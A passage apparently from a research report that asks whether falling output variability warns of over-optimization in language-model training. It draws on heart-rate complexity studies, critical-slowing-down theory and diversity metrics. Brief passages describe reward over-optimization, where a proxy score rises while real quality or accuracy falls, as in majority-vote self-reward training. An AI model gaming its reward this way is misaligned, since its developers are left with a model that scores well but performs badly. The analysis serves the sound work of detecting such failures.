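People whose pulse had higher entropy declined more slowly. A one-standard-deviation increase in entropy corresponded to being about three years younger. Conventional measures of pulse variability showed no association with decline. If that holds up, early signs of decline appear in the pattern of pulse fluctuations rather than in their size.

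When researchers compare several measures, one may succeed by chance. This result has some outside support, because *Resting Heartbeat Complexity Predicts All‐Cause and Cardiorespiratory Mortality* (Gao, Gaba and colleagues, 2021) had already linked the complexity of resting heartbeats to deaths in the UK Biobank, a large health study.

Results for conventional variability are less consistent. The review *Heart Meets Brain* describes several long-term studies. In one, low variability in a 10-second recording predicted a faster decline on a coding test. In the Whitehall II study, low variability did not predict later test performance, but it did predict a steeper decline on one test. In the Framingham Offspring study, low variability was not associated with dementia overall, but it was among people who were 60 or older at the start. In a study of 71 people, participants with mild impairment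 whose variability rose more in response to a stress test later lost more memory.

The 503-person study does not establish the direction of causation. It also measured complexity only once, so it shows that people with low complexity later decline faster, but not that complexity drops before decline begins. Some participants may have been declining for years before the first visit. Sturmberg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not understand the order in which normal and abnormal patterns of variability appear over a lifetime. Doctors have tried heart-rate monitoring as a real-time warning of infection in newborns, but most of the evidence for the complexity hypothesis compares different people rather than tracking one person's complexity over time.

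### When complexity rises instead

Vaillancourt and Newell challenged the loss-of-complexity hypothesis in 2002, arguing that aging and disease can either lower or raise complexity. *Linear and Nonlinear Heart Rate Variability Indexes in Clinical Practice* reports that they found increased complexity in several diseases and thought the direction of change depended on whether the healthy system oscillates or settles at a fixed point.

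Morrison and Newell (2012), in *Aging, Neuromuscular Decline, and the Change in Physiological and Behavioral Complexity*, explain the argument with two simple tasks. In the first, people press with a constant force. They do this best by combining many small, independent corrections, which makes the force irregular. Older people make fewer such corrections, and their force is less complex. In the second, people press harder and softer to follow a smooth wave, which requires the muscles to work together in one simple rhythm. Older people find it harder to simplify their movements this way, and their force is more complex than young people's.

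Both changes can occur in the same person. Morrison and Newell cite a study in which patients with Parkinson's disease had less complex tremor but more complex body sway than healthy people their age. On this view, aging reduces the ability to adjust complexity to the task.

Porta, Faes and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Age on Complexity and Causality of the Cardiovascular Control*, found a similar reversal in the heart. They recorded 100 healthy nonsmokers aged 21 to 70, first lying down and then standing. For stretches of 256 beats, they used three methods to calculate how poorly recent heartbeats, blood pressure and breathing predicted each signal's next value. They counted less predictable signals as more complex.

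| Change with increasing age | Lying down | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of beat intervals | Falls | Falls |
| Complexity of beat intervals | Falls | Rises (two of three methods) |
| Variance of blood pressure | Rises | No clear change |
| Complexity of blood pressure | Falls (two of three methods) | No clear change |
| Complexity of breathing | No clear change | No clear change |

When the volunteers stood, the variance of their beat intervals fell with age while the complexity rose. When they lay down, the variance of their blood pressure rose with age while its complexity fell. The effects were modest. The correlation between age and heartbeat complexity was about −0.35 when lying down, so age accounted for roughly 12% of the differences between people. When standing, the correlation was about 0.21, and age accounted for roughly 4% of the differences.

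Porta and colleagues measured unpredictability, which is highest for white noise. The rise on standing could therefore mean that older hearts become more random, and it need not contradict the multiscale form of the hypothesis. Porta and colleagues interpret the rise as a weaker response to standing. Both explanations fit the idea that older people adjust less when conditions change.

*Harnessing Nonlinear Mechanics to Transform Medical Diagnostics* (Nataraj and Hemmati, 2025) describes disease as a loss of complexity that can take the form of either excessive regularity or randomness. This accommodates the conflicting findings, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to disprove. *Changing complexity in aging* (Kirkwood, 2002) calls changing complexity "a metric not an hypothesis", which is a fair criticism if a rise and a fall both count as confirmation. Vaillancourt and Newell's version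 can be tested if researchers decide what pattern the task requires before they look at the results.

The choice of settings adds another difficulty. Balasubramanian and Nagaraj found higher sample entropy in young people when the tolerance was 20% or 30% of the standard deviation, but higher entropy in old people when it was 25%. Sample entropy normally falls as the tolerance widens, so the values at 25% should lie between those at 20% and 30%, which leaves almost no room for a reversal. A calculation error seems more likely than a real age difference that appears only at 25%. Balasubramanian and Nagaraj advise against 25% because it gives elderly people the higher score, but that assumes the conclusion the measure is meant to test. In *Assessing Complexity in Physiological Systems Through Biomedical Signals Analysis II*, Castiglioni, Faes and colleagues (2025) still list standard procedures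 and reliable measures for short, noisy recordings among the field's unsolved problems.

### Heart rate as a confounder

When the heart beats faster, the intervals between beats usually vary less, partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a person's heart rate rises and falls by 3 beats per minute around its average. If the average is 60, the interval between beats ranges from 952 to 1,053 milliseconds, a spread of about 100. If the average is 120, the interval ranges from 488 to 513 milliseconds, a spread of about 25. Anyone who compares variability in milliseconds without accounting for heart rate could therefore mistake a fast heart for an unhealthy one.

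Heart rate does not explain all the findings. Average beat intervals were similar in all three of West and Turalska's groups, at 785, 807 and 798 milliseconds, so heart rate can't account for the lower variability in heart failure. In the study by Porta and colleagues, the average interval had no relation to age when people lay down, but it did when they stood, which makes the age trend on standing harder to interpret.

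PhysioNet notes that even elite endurance athletes lose much of their heart rate complexity at peak effort. It returns as they recover. Their hearts are working extremely well during that effort, so it would be wrong to treat the low complexity as a sign of disease. In severe heart failure, by contrast, the heartbeat at rest already resembles that of a healthy person close to exhaustion, and it changes less between rest and activity.

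PhysioNet attributes the difference to a "complexity reserve" that healthy people can draw on when a task demands it. This is a hypothesis, and the complexity of a signal is not the same as the body's spare capacity. *The Preservation of Functional Reserve* separates the two, defining functional reserve as the capacity beyond what basic independence requires, which lets a person recover from an infection or an operation. Low complexity may be a sign that this reserve is shrinking, but doctors need another way to measure how much is left.

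### What carries over to AI

In an aging body, complexity falls because control loops fail or become disconnected, so the loss is a direct result of damage, whereas training can narrow a model's behavior without damaging anything. The body is also not being optimized against a score, and physiology has no equivalent of the gap between proxy and gold reward. Evidence that diseased hearts have simpler rhythms is therefore not evidence that a model with less varied outputs is over-optimized.

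Sample entropy and multiscale entropy depend on the order of events in time, so they do not apply directly to separate answers to the same prompt, which have no such order. They could apply to a long series of actions by an AI agent.

Some practical lessons from heart research still apply to AI models. An alarm for low entropy would miss a model that has begun to produce random text, just as it would miss atrial fibrillation. Results also depend on whether researchers measure variety in words or in ideas, since a model's answers may all make the same argument in different words. Comparisons are fair only when the prompts and sampling settings match, because both affect a model's variability, much as posture and exercise affect a heart's.

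The studies of standing, exercise and muscle force also suggest that how much variability changes between tasks may be more informative than its level on any one task. A good model should give nearly the same answer every time to a question with one correct answer, and a wide range of answers when someone asks for a story. If variability on the two kinds of prompt grew more alike during training, the model might be losing its ability to adjust. This is only an analogy, and to test it, researchers would need to track both variability and gold reward during training runs.

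## Critical slowing down, and why it predicts more variation rather than less

The theory of tipping points predicts that a system will often vary more before it fails, whereas physiologists usually expect a failing system to vary less, or in a simpler way. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system abruptly into a different state, as when a lake fills with algae. Near many of these thresholds, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down, and it makes fluctuations larger and longer-lasting. If over-optimization were a tipping point of this kind, its early sign would be a rise in variation, so an alarm set to detect a fall would miss it.

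### How slow recovery raises variance

A ball sits near the bottom of a valley while the ground shakes at random. Its distance from the bottom is x, the slope pulls it back at rate k, and the shaking has strength σ. If the shaking stopped, x would shrink in proportion to exp(−kt).

The variance of x settles where two effects balance. The shaking adds σ² to the variance per unit of time. The slope removes 2k times the variance, because squared distances shrink at twice the rate of distances. Setting the two equal gives:

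variance = σ²/2k

Autocorrelation is the correlation between x now and x after an interval Δt. New shaking is unrelated to the ball's old position, so the only link is whatever remains of the old displacement:

autocorrelation = exp(−kΔt)

With σ = 1 and Δt = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Return rate k | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 |
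| 0.01 | 50 | 0.99 |

The return rate, k, depends on how sharply the valley curves. In the standard tipping point, called a fold, the valley floor flattens as it merges with a neighboring hilltop, and k reaches zero when the valley disappears. Near a fold, k shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. Variance has therefore grown by only 41% when the system is halfway to the threshold. Most of the increase comes much later, with variance reaching ten times its starting value after 99% of the distance.

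Variance also depends on the strength of the random disturbances, σ. Doubling σ quadruples the variance without making the system less stable. Autocorrelation does not depend on σ, which is a good reason to track both.

### When a narrowing valley lowers variance

Variance can also fall before a collapse. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson study a valley whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β, in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019). Near the bottom, the return rate is k = 2β²√(3α). Lowering α to zero flattens the valley and produces ordinary slowing. Raising β narrows the valley without changing its depth.

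If β doubles, k quadruples, the variance falls to a quarter of its previous value, and autocorrelation falls too. But the edge of the valley is half as far away, and random shaking carries the ball out in a quarter of the time, on average. So the system is more likely to collapse even though it fluctuates less.

Titus and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated species that loses territory to a competitor and dies out if its population drops too low. They ran the simulation 5,000 times. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half as the territory shrank, and every population had collapsed by time 871.

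The same fall in variance is harmless if the valley gets deeper as it narrows, because the ball becomes harder to dislodge. If the valley both flattens and narrows, the two effects can cancel and neither signal appears. Critical speeding up therefore gives some theoretical support for treating low variability as a warning, but only if we already know how the valley is changing.

### Fluctuation over time and diversity across outputs

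Both theories concern how one quantity fluctuates over time around a settled state, whereas output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ at one moment. Suppose developers record a model's policy entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token, after every training step. In one run it stays within 0.01 of 2 nats, while in another it swings between 0.1 and 0.5 nats. The second run's entropy fluctuates more over time, but its outputs are much less varied.

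| Theory | Fluctuation over time | Diversity across outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Critical slowing down | Grows and lasts longer | No general prediction |
| Critical speeding up | Shrinks and fades faster | No general prediction |
| Loss of complexity in physiology | Usually becomes simpler | No prediction |
| Optimization under a KL penalty | No prediction | Usually falls in the end, even with a sound proxy |

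Larger swings from step to step are therefore not evidence that a model's answers have become more varied, so a fall in output diversity doesn't count against critical slowing down.

Training also does not fit the picture of a settled state well. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, notes that the statistics of the training data can change during a run and that developers follow a schedule for changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Either change can alter fluctuations without a tipping point.

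For example, suppose a single weight is near the bottom of a valley with curvature h, and the learning rate is η. Each step multiplies the weight's displacement by 1 − ηh, which is also its autocorrelation from one step to the next. If ηh starts at 0.1, halving the learning rate raises autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.95 and roughly halves the variance. The higher autocorrelation would suggest more danger and the lower variance less, even though the valley has not changed.

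A very high learning rate reverses the usual autocorrelation signal. When ηh exceeds 1, each step overshoots the bottom, and at 2 the weight bounces from side to side without settling. As ηh approaches 2, variance rises but autocorrelation falls toward −1. *Learning from the past* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pattern in clusters of chick heart cells, where variance rises and autocorrelation falls before the steady beat gives way to an alternating one.

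### The record outside AI

In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed rising variance and autocorrelation as general warning signals for tipping points. Ma and colleagues report that researchers later found such rises before abrupt changes in ecosystems, the climate, heart tissue and engineered systems. Ma and colleagues also list many ways the signals can fail. A record may be too short or too noisy, conditions may shift partway through it, or the change may have a cause that doesn't involve critical slowing down.

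In the best-known field experiment, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake until its food web reorganized, and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. Such signs were less reliable in later tests on systems that nobody was manipulating. O'Brien and colleagues (2023) examined plankton records from lakes around the world and found that most indicators did no better than chance. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) found no evidence of slowing before epileptic seizures.

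Results also depend on which quantity researchers measure. In *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013), Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues derived the warning signals for mathematical models of power grids. In a simple generator model, the variance of the rotor's angle contains a term that grows without limit at the tipping point, but the variance of its speed has no such term, so someone who monitored only the speed could miss the danger. Slowing did occur in the models, though sometimes only very close to the tipping point. The variance of voltage gave earlier and more consistent warning.

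Ma and colleagues tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose before twelve past transitions: seven losses of oxygen in the ancient Mediterranean, two endings of ice ages, and three abrupt changes in building activity among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest. Variance rose before nine of them and autocorrelation before seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, nine or more rises would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and seven or more about 39% of the time. Even this comparison overstates the evidence for the signals, because some transitions came from the same sediment core and aren't fully independent.

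A classifier that Ma and colleagues trained on artificial variations of earlier transitions in the same system did better. Its estimated probability of a coming transition rose before all twelve. They also tested how well it distinguished periods near a transition from periods far from one. It beat both standard signals in four of six comparisons, tied with autocorrelation on the chick hearts and lost to it on one sediment core. The method needs records of earlier collapses, which an AI developer could collect by saving failed training runs.

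In climate models, rising carbon dioxide can make low clouds break up suddenly. Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, report that the standard signals were also unreliable in the systems they studied, including a model of this breakup. They instead trained a neural network on the period before the change and monitored when its forecasts began to violate known physical constraints. This method predicted the breakup nearly two and a half years ahead, with an error of ten days.

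Laboratory systems allow a more direct test, because researchers can disturb them and time the recovery. In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) briefly disturbed a laser as they raised its power toward the threshold where it starts to emit light. Single responses varied widely, but their average duration peaked at the threshold. Disturbances of one microsecond produced no useful response below the threshold, but responses to disturbances of 2.5 microseconds lengthened as the laser approached it, which gave a warning.

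The warning disappeared when Marconi and colleagues raised the power quickly. The laser then recovered most slowly after it had already passed its threshold. According to their theory, this point was about 6% above the threshold at the fastest speed. A training run that changes a model rapidly could produce the same kind of delay.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Studies of famous collapses estimate how often a warning signal comes before a collapse, but a forecaster needs to know how often a collapse follows the signal. In 2012, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out that research on tipping points had confused these two probabilities. A prosecutor makes a similar mistake by arguing that a person who matches the evidence is unlikely to be innocent because an innocent person would rarely match it.

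Suppose researchers examine 1,000 periods, of which 50 end in collapse. Although variance rises in 40 of those 50, it also rises in 380 of the other 950, so only 40 of the 420 rises, or about 10%, come before a collapse.

Choosing cases because they collapsed creates a further bias. Even if k stays constant, a run of random shocks can, on rare occasions, carry the ball out of the valley. Just before it escapes, the ball must travel far from the bottom, and it often takes several steps in the same direction. Variance and autocorrelation therefore tend to rise at the end of the record, although the valley never became less stable. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could collapse only by chance and found a higher rate of false alarms when they selected the ones that collapsed.

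The lake experiment avoids much of this bias because the ecologists chose the lake in advance, caused the change themselves and had a second lake for comparison. The twelve historical transitions are more exposed to it, although comparing them with quieter periods helps reduce it. AI researchers would introduce the same bias if they studied only training runs that ended badly, so they need to choose the runs and the alarm before they know the outcomes.

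### Does collapse by feedback come without warning?

*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) argues that no statistical warning is possible in a large class of systems that reinforce their own frequent behaviors. In each round, its model of a choice among N options raises every option's probability to the power α, rescales the results to add up to one, and replaces a fraction β of the total with an even spread over all the options. An α above 1 makes common options more common, while β restores some variety. The equations can represent a language model retrained on its own output mixed with a share β of outside data.

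If all options start out equally likely, a small disturbance is multiplied by λ = (1 − β)α each round. It fades if λ is below 1 and grows if λ is above 1, so the threshold is α = 1/(1 − β). With 50 options and β = 0.003, entropy at the threshold can drop from 3.91 nats to 1.18.

Truong and Truong reason that variance and autocorrelation stay finite up to the threshold and don't signal it in advance, because the drop is abrupt. This conflicts with their own factor λ. If random sampling adds a new disturbance with a variance of 1 each round, the autocorrelation between rounds is λ and the total variance is 1/(1 − λ²).

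| λ | Rounds for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 231 | 0.997 | 167 |

In this approximation, variance and recovery time grow without limit as λ approaches 1, which is called critical slowing down. An abrupt drop doesn't rule out slowing, since a fold, the textbook case of slowing, also ends in a jump. Truong and Truong misclassify folds as continuous transitions, and they argue that there is no warning without measuring variance or autocorrelation below the threshold. The laser is further evidence against their claim, because it shows slowing and has a transcritical threshold, the type their proof assigns to their own model.

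A better argument would be that random noise could cause a collapse before the threshold. In Truong and Truong's neural network experiments, both the varied state and the collapsed state were stable from 97% of the threshold upward. But λ is already 0.97 there, so a disturbance takes 23 rounds to halve, compared with one round at λ = 0.5. In the equations, the range where noise could cause a collapse is even narrower. Nothing is amplified at α = 1, so with β = 0.003 a collapsed state cannot persist below 99.7% of the threshold.

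Their conclusion does hold for a system that starts beyond the threshold. Truong and Truong calculate that published experiments on models trained on their own output were 6% to 36% above it. Such a system never approaches the threshold from below, so there is no slowing to detect. A disturbance would double about every 12 rounds at 6% above the threshold and about every 2 rounds at 36%. Developers could still notice entropy falling, but by then the collapse would have begun.

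The model also has one case where larger fluctuations come with lower diversity. Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely, so any deviation from that state reduces it. With 10,000 samples per round, the average entropy loss under a standard approximation is 0.003 nats when λ = 0.5 and 0.12 nats when λ = 0.99. Diversity would fall by about 3% before the collapse, as variance rose. This happens because the system, unlike a trained language model, starts at maximum diversity.

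### A collapse with no settled state

Some training collapses do not begin from an equilibrium. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) analyzes a method in which a model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. With prolonged training, the reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, and eventually the model may give the same answer to every problem. Ding cites earlier experiments that were stable with 128 or fewer training problems but not with 512 or more.

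His explanation is a race between two processes. The probability of the majority answer to each problem rises, but the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a small common bias can also push all the answers in the same direction. In the simplest version, with two possible answers and three attempts per problem, this bias grows only while the probability of each answer is between about 21% and 79%. Adding problems slows the first process but not the second, which gives the bias more time to dominate. Random sampling starts the bias, so near the critical number of problems, otherwise identical runs can end differently.

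The model's confidence keeps changing throughout, so it has no settled state to return to and no return rate k that could fall. Ding stresses that this is not the instability of a fixed point. Growing similarity between answers to unrelated problems would be a more useful sign, but researchers would miss it if they measured diversity one problem at a time.

### Fluctuation peaks during language-model training

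Language models sometimes acquire an ability abruptly, and several groups have looked for unusual variation around these jumps. *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a toy network that learns to find a path from a question to an answer. As its success rate jumped, the variance of path length rose to a sharp peak and then fell. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same peak for individual problems in a version trained on many problems at once.

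They compare these peaks to physical phase transitions, but a simpler explanation is that any switch from mostly failing to mostly succeeding would produce a peak in the middle. Suppose successful paths take 7 steps and failed ones run to the limit of 200. If a fraction p succeeds, the variance of length is p(1 − p) × 193², which is highest when half the paths succeed. The measure is also the spread across samples at one stage of training rather than fluctuation over time, so it doesn't test critical slowing down.

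Cai and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single addition problem in base 7. Accuracy on 128 new problems peaked at about 7% around the time that accuracy on the training problem jumped, then declined as training continued, even though the score on the training problem stayed perfect. This resembles over-optimization, and variance in the toy network was falling at the corresponding stage. But the variance peak and the decline in accuracy come from different systems, so they do not show that a fall in variance would have warned of the decline.

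Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a small model on Shakespeare, one character at a time, in five runs. The number of different misspelled words in its output peaked near step 250, just as it was starting to form real words, and the sharp loss of variety that followed was a sign of learning.

*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) reports slowing within generated text, measured by how the proportion of proper nouns settles as a text gets longer. From about training step 100, this proportion takes longest to settle at intermediate sampling temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). This slowing is a property of a model that has begun to learn language, and it does not indicate whether harm is coming.

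Apart from the erratic turn counts before one training failure, the clearest early signal appeared in the training updates rather than the outputs. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Arnold and Lörch on abrupt changes in behavior during alignment fine-tuning. The size of the gradient, which determines how strongly each step pushes the weights, peaked well before the behavior changed. However, a large gradient is neither slow recovery nor a loss of variability.

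## How the variability of a model is measured

To test whether variability falls before quality does, researchers need a numerical measure of variability. There are many such measures, and one can rise while another falls.

### Four levels of variability

Variability within a prompt is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, and variability across prompts is how much its answers to different prompts differ. Variability over training time is how much a quantity such as policy entropy fluctuates from step to step. Variability across agents is how much several models, or copies of one model, differ from one another.

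Variability within a prompt can fall while variability across prompts hardly changes. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both in models that summarize Reddit posts. They compared 16 summaries of the same post, for each of 500 posts, and then compared single summaries of different posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning, than those from a model with only supervised fine-tuning. Across posts, the difference between the models was small. A developer who tracked only variability across prompts could easily have missed the change.

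When several agents are measured together, their pooled choices can hide whether the variability is within each agent or between agents. Suppose four agents can each take one of four routes. Each agent might always take its own route, so that all the variability is between agents, or each might pick a route uniformly at random, so that all of it is within agents. The entropy of the pooled choices is 1.39 nats in both cases, so researchers have to examine each agent's choices separately to tell the cases apart.

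### Measures based on words and tokens

Policy entropy takes little extra computation to track because the model already computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers calculate the entropy of that distribution at each position and average over positions. The result depends on how many uncertain choices there are, whether or not they change the meaning. Suppose a model picks evenly between two different 100-token solutions at the first token and has no uncertainty afterward. Its average entropy is 0.007 nats per token. A model that always gives the same 100-token solution, but picks evenly between two synonyms at ten positions, has ten times the average entropy. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore separates token-level diversity from output diversity, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

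Other measures count n-grams, which are runs of n successive tokens. The simplest, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. It tends to fall as answers get longer, because common words recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) try to correct for this. If a set contains T n-grams, U of them different, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then:

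EAD = U / [V(1 − (1 − 1/V)^T)]

The denominator is the number of different items expected in T random draws from V equally likely ones. The correction is often small. With 16 answers of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is about 14,800 instead of 16,000, which raises the score by 8%. Real text repeats common words far more often than random draws from equally likely words would, so the correction leaves some of the effect of length in the score.

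Two papers can also use the name EAD for different formulas. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses the vocabulary size as V for every n, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets V to the vocabulary size raised to the power n. For pairs of tokens in the example above, the second formula makes V ten billion, and the correction practically disappears.

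A model's answers can vary in wording while being similar in content. Karouzos and colleagues compared stories written by the language model Olmo 3 before and after post-training. EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a measure of differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. EAD also counts repetition within a single answer, so a model that stops repeating itself within each story can score higher even if its stories become more alike.

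### Measures based on meaning

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction.

An average over pairs can't show whether the answers form a few tight groups. The Vendi Score can, because it estimates the effective number of different answers:

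1. Put the similarities between all pairs of answers in a square table, with 1 on the diagonal, and divide every entry by the number of answers.
2. Find the eigenvalues of the table, which add up to one.
3. Compute their entropy and raise e to that power.

For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the table has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.325 nats, and the score is about 1.38 effective answers. Two identical answers would score 1, and two unrelated answers would score 2.

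The following two sets of 16 answers have the same mean distance but very different Vendi Scores:

| Set of answers | Mean embedding distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated answers, each repeated eight times | 0.53 | 2.0 |
| Sixteen answers, with a similarity of 0.47 between every pair | 0.53 | 7.7 |

Both measures usually rely on the same embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between them is therefore not independent confirmation.

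Natural language inference (NLI) scores measure disagreement among a model's answers. A classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is one minus the average difference between the first probability and the second, over all pairs of answers in both directions. It is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically independent, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications. These classifiers are trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one answer with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on. An extra sentence at the start of one answer can misalign the rest. A high score may reflect a real range of views or an inconsistent model. In Kirk and colleagues' study, NLI scores did not differ meaningfully between models that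 differed clearly in wording and embedding distance.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after they are grouped by meaning. For mathematics, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by their final result. The paper describes high values as a sign of diverse reasoning paths, but ten different proofs of the same result would score zero. Semantic entropy should also fall to zero as a model masters a question with one correct result.

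The measured entropy also depends on how the groups of answers are weighted. Cao and colleagues add up the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in each group. If 16 samples split evenly between two results, counting them gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. But if one sample is a thousand times as probable as each of the others, weighting by probability gives only 0.05. For 100-token answers, a thousandfold difference in probability requires an average log-probability difference of only 0.07 nats per token.

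Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for RLVR, already computes the spread of rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the answers is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 when 8 of 16 answers are correct, 0.24 when 15 are, and zero when all or none are. This measure shows whether a prompt still provides a training signal, but it is a poor guide to how varied the behavior is, because it is zero both for sixteen different wrong answers and for sixteen copies of a correct one.

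Unlike sample entropy and multiscale entropy, none of these measures takes the order of events into account.

### Choices that create or hide a drop

Sampling temperature directly affects measured variability. Karouzos and colleagues sampled one base model at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and again at 0.6. The lower setting reduced EAD by 18% on average, embedding distance by 11% and NLI diversity by 3%. On one set of news summaries, however, embedding distance rose by 10%, perhaps because they also changed top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens.

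The way a model picks tokens can matter even more. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that 71% of token pairs in a sample of training text were distinct. The same OLMo model reached 57% with ordinary sampling but only 32% when it always picked the most likely token, which nearly tripled its shortfall from the training text.

Tevet and Berant (2020) report in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* that raising the temperature restores mostly variety of wording. At a temperature of 0.25, a model ended a story about a burning house with "It was a fire" four times out of five. At 1.1, one ending was "Several shells, the fire department came just in time."

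The number of samples can create an apparent trend too. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) shows that a measure of semantic diversity shrinks toward zero as samples accumulate if a model can express only a limited number of meanings. Suppose a model picks evenly among four unrelated meanings. On average, the measures come out as follows:

| Answers sampled | Different meanings per answer | Mean embedding distance | Vendi Score |
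|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 3.9 |

As the number of answers analyzed grows, one measure falls, one stays the same and one rises, even though the model hasn't changed. This is a problem when researchers analyze only valid answers, because a better model gives more of them. The number of different meanings divided by the number of answers may then fall simply because the model has improved.

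Length is harder to control. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity among models that follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, don't work well on long answers, and note that RLHF tends to lengthen answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked for a length effect by comparing tasks. Answers to grade-school math problems and to trick questions both averaged about 140 words, but the answers to trick questions were twice as varied. This shows that length doesn't determine diversity across tasks, but it could still have an effect when training makes a model's answers to the same prompt longer.

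The choice of prompts affects the average variability because questions differ in how much their answers should vary. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted distinct final answers and found that reinforcement learning reduced their number overall, with a larger reduction on questions the model had not yet solved. Reporting solved and unsolved questions separately is useful because training is meant to make answers converge on the solved ones, while convergence on the unsolved ones means the model is repeating wrong answers.

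Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, can reduce diversity by themselves. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for this finding. Comparing a base model without a template to a tuned model with one therefore mixes the effects of training and format.

There are so many embedding options that a researcher could keep trying them until one shows a drop in variability. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) calls this a selection problem and addresses it by fixing a set of measures in advance. Processing choices raise the same concern. *Mind the Gap* (2025) left its embeddings unscaled for one measure because scaling them to equal length gave "unintuitive results". That may have been sensible, but choosing a method by its results makes it easier to find what one expects.

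### Agreement with human judgments

Tevet and Berant tested the measures on sets of responses whose variety was known in advance. Workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible, then made a second set by rephrasing one of them five times. The table shows how often the best single cutoff on each measure's score correctly identified the kind of set. Guessing would be right half the time.

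| Task | Distinct n-grams | Sentence embeddings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings for a story | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Replies to a Reddit comment | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| Continuations of three words | 68% | 81% | 89% |

Embeddings are clearly better than word counts at detecting different content. Later work supports this on average, but not for every task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports overall correlations with human judgments of 0.80 for embedding diversity, 0.64 for vocabulary and 0.26 for how well the texts compress. In one category of tasks, the correlation for embeddings was only 0.43. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses a newer measure, based on the probability a language model assigns to each further answer. This measure was 4 to 21 percentage points less accurate than sentence embeddings on Tevet and Berant's type of test.

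Zhang, Peng and Bollegala found in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* that word-based measures gave high diversity scores even to randomly generated sentences.

Human ratings are also flawed. Tevet and Berant found that people underrate the diversity of poor-quality sets of responses and struggle to judge more than ten responses at a time. This bias against poor quality may explain a result in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), where one training method did worse on diversity with human raters than with the automatic measure.

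Some researchers instead use a language model to judge how varied responses are. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that its judge agreed with people on most prompts about which of two models was more varied. This is weak evidence that the judge can recognize variety, because people chose the same model almost every time, and a judge that always chose that model would also have agreed with them on most prompts.

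Diversity scores are more trustworthy when averaged than when taken singly. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared scores from a language-model judge, embeddings and n-grams. The scores correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.67 when averaged over many outputs, but agreed less on individual sets of answers. An alarm for lost variability should therefore depend on an average over many prompts.

### Why scoring single outputs can't reveal narrowing

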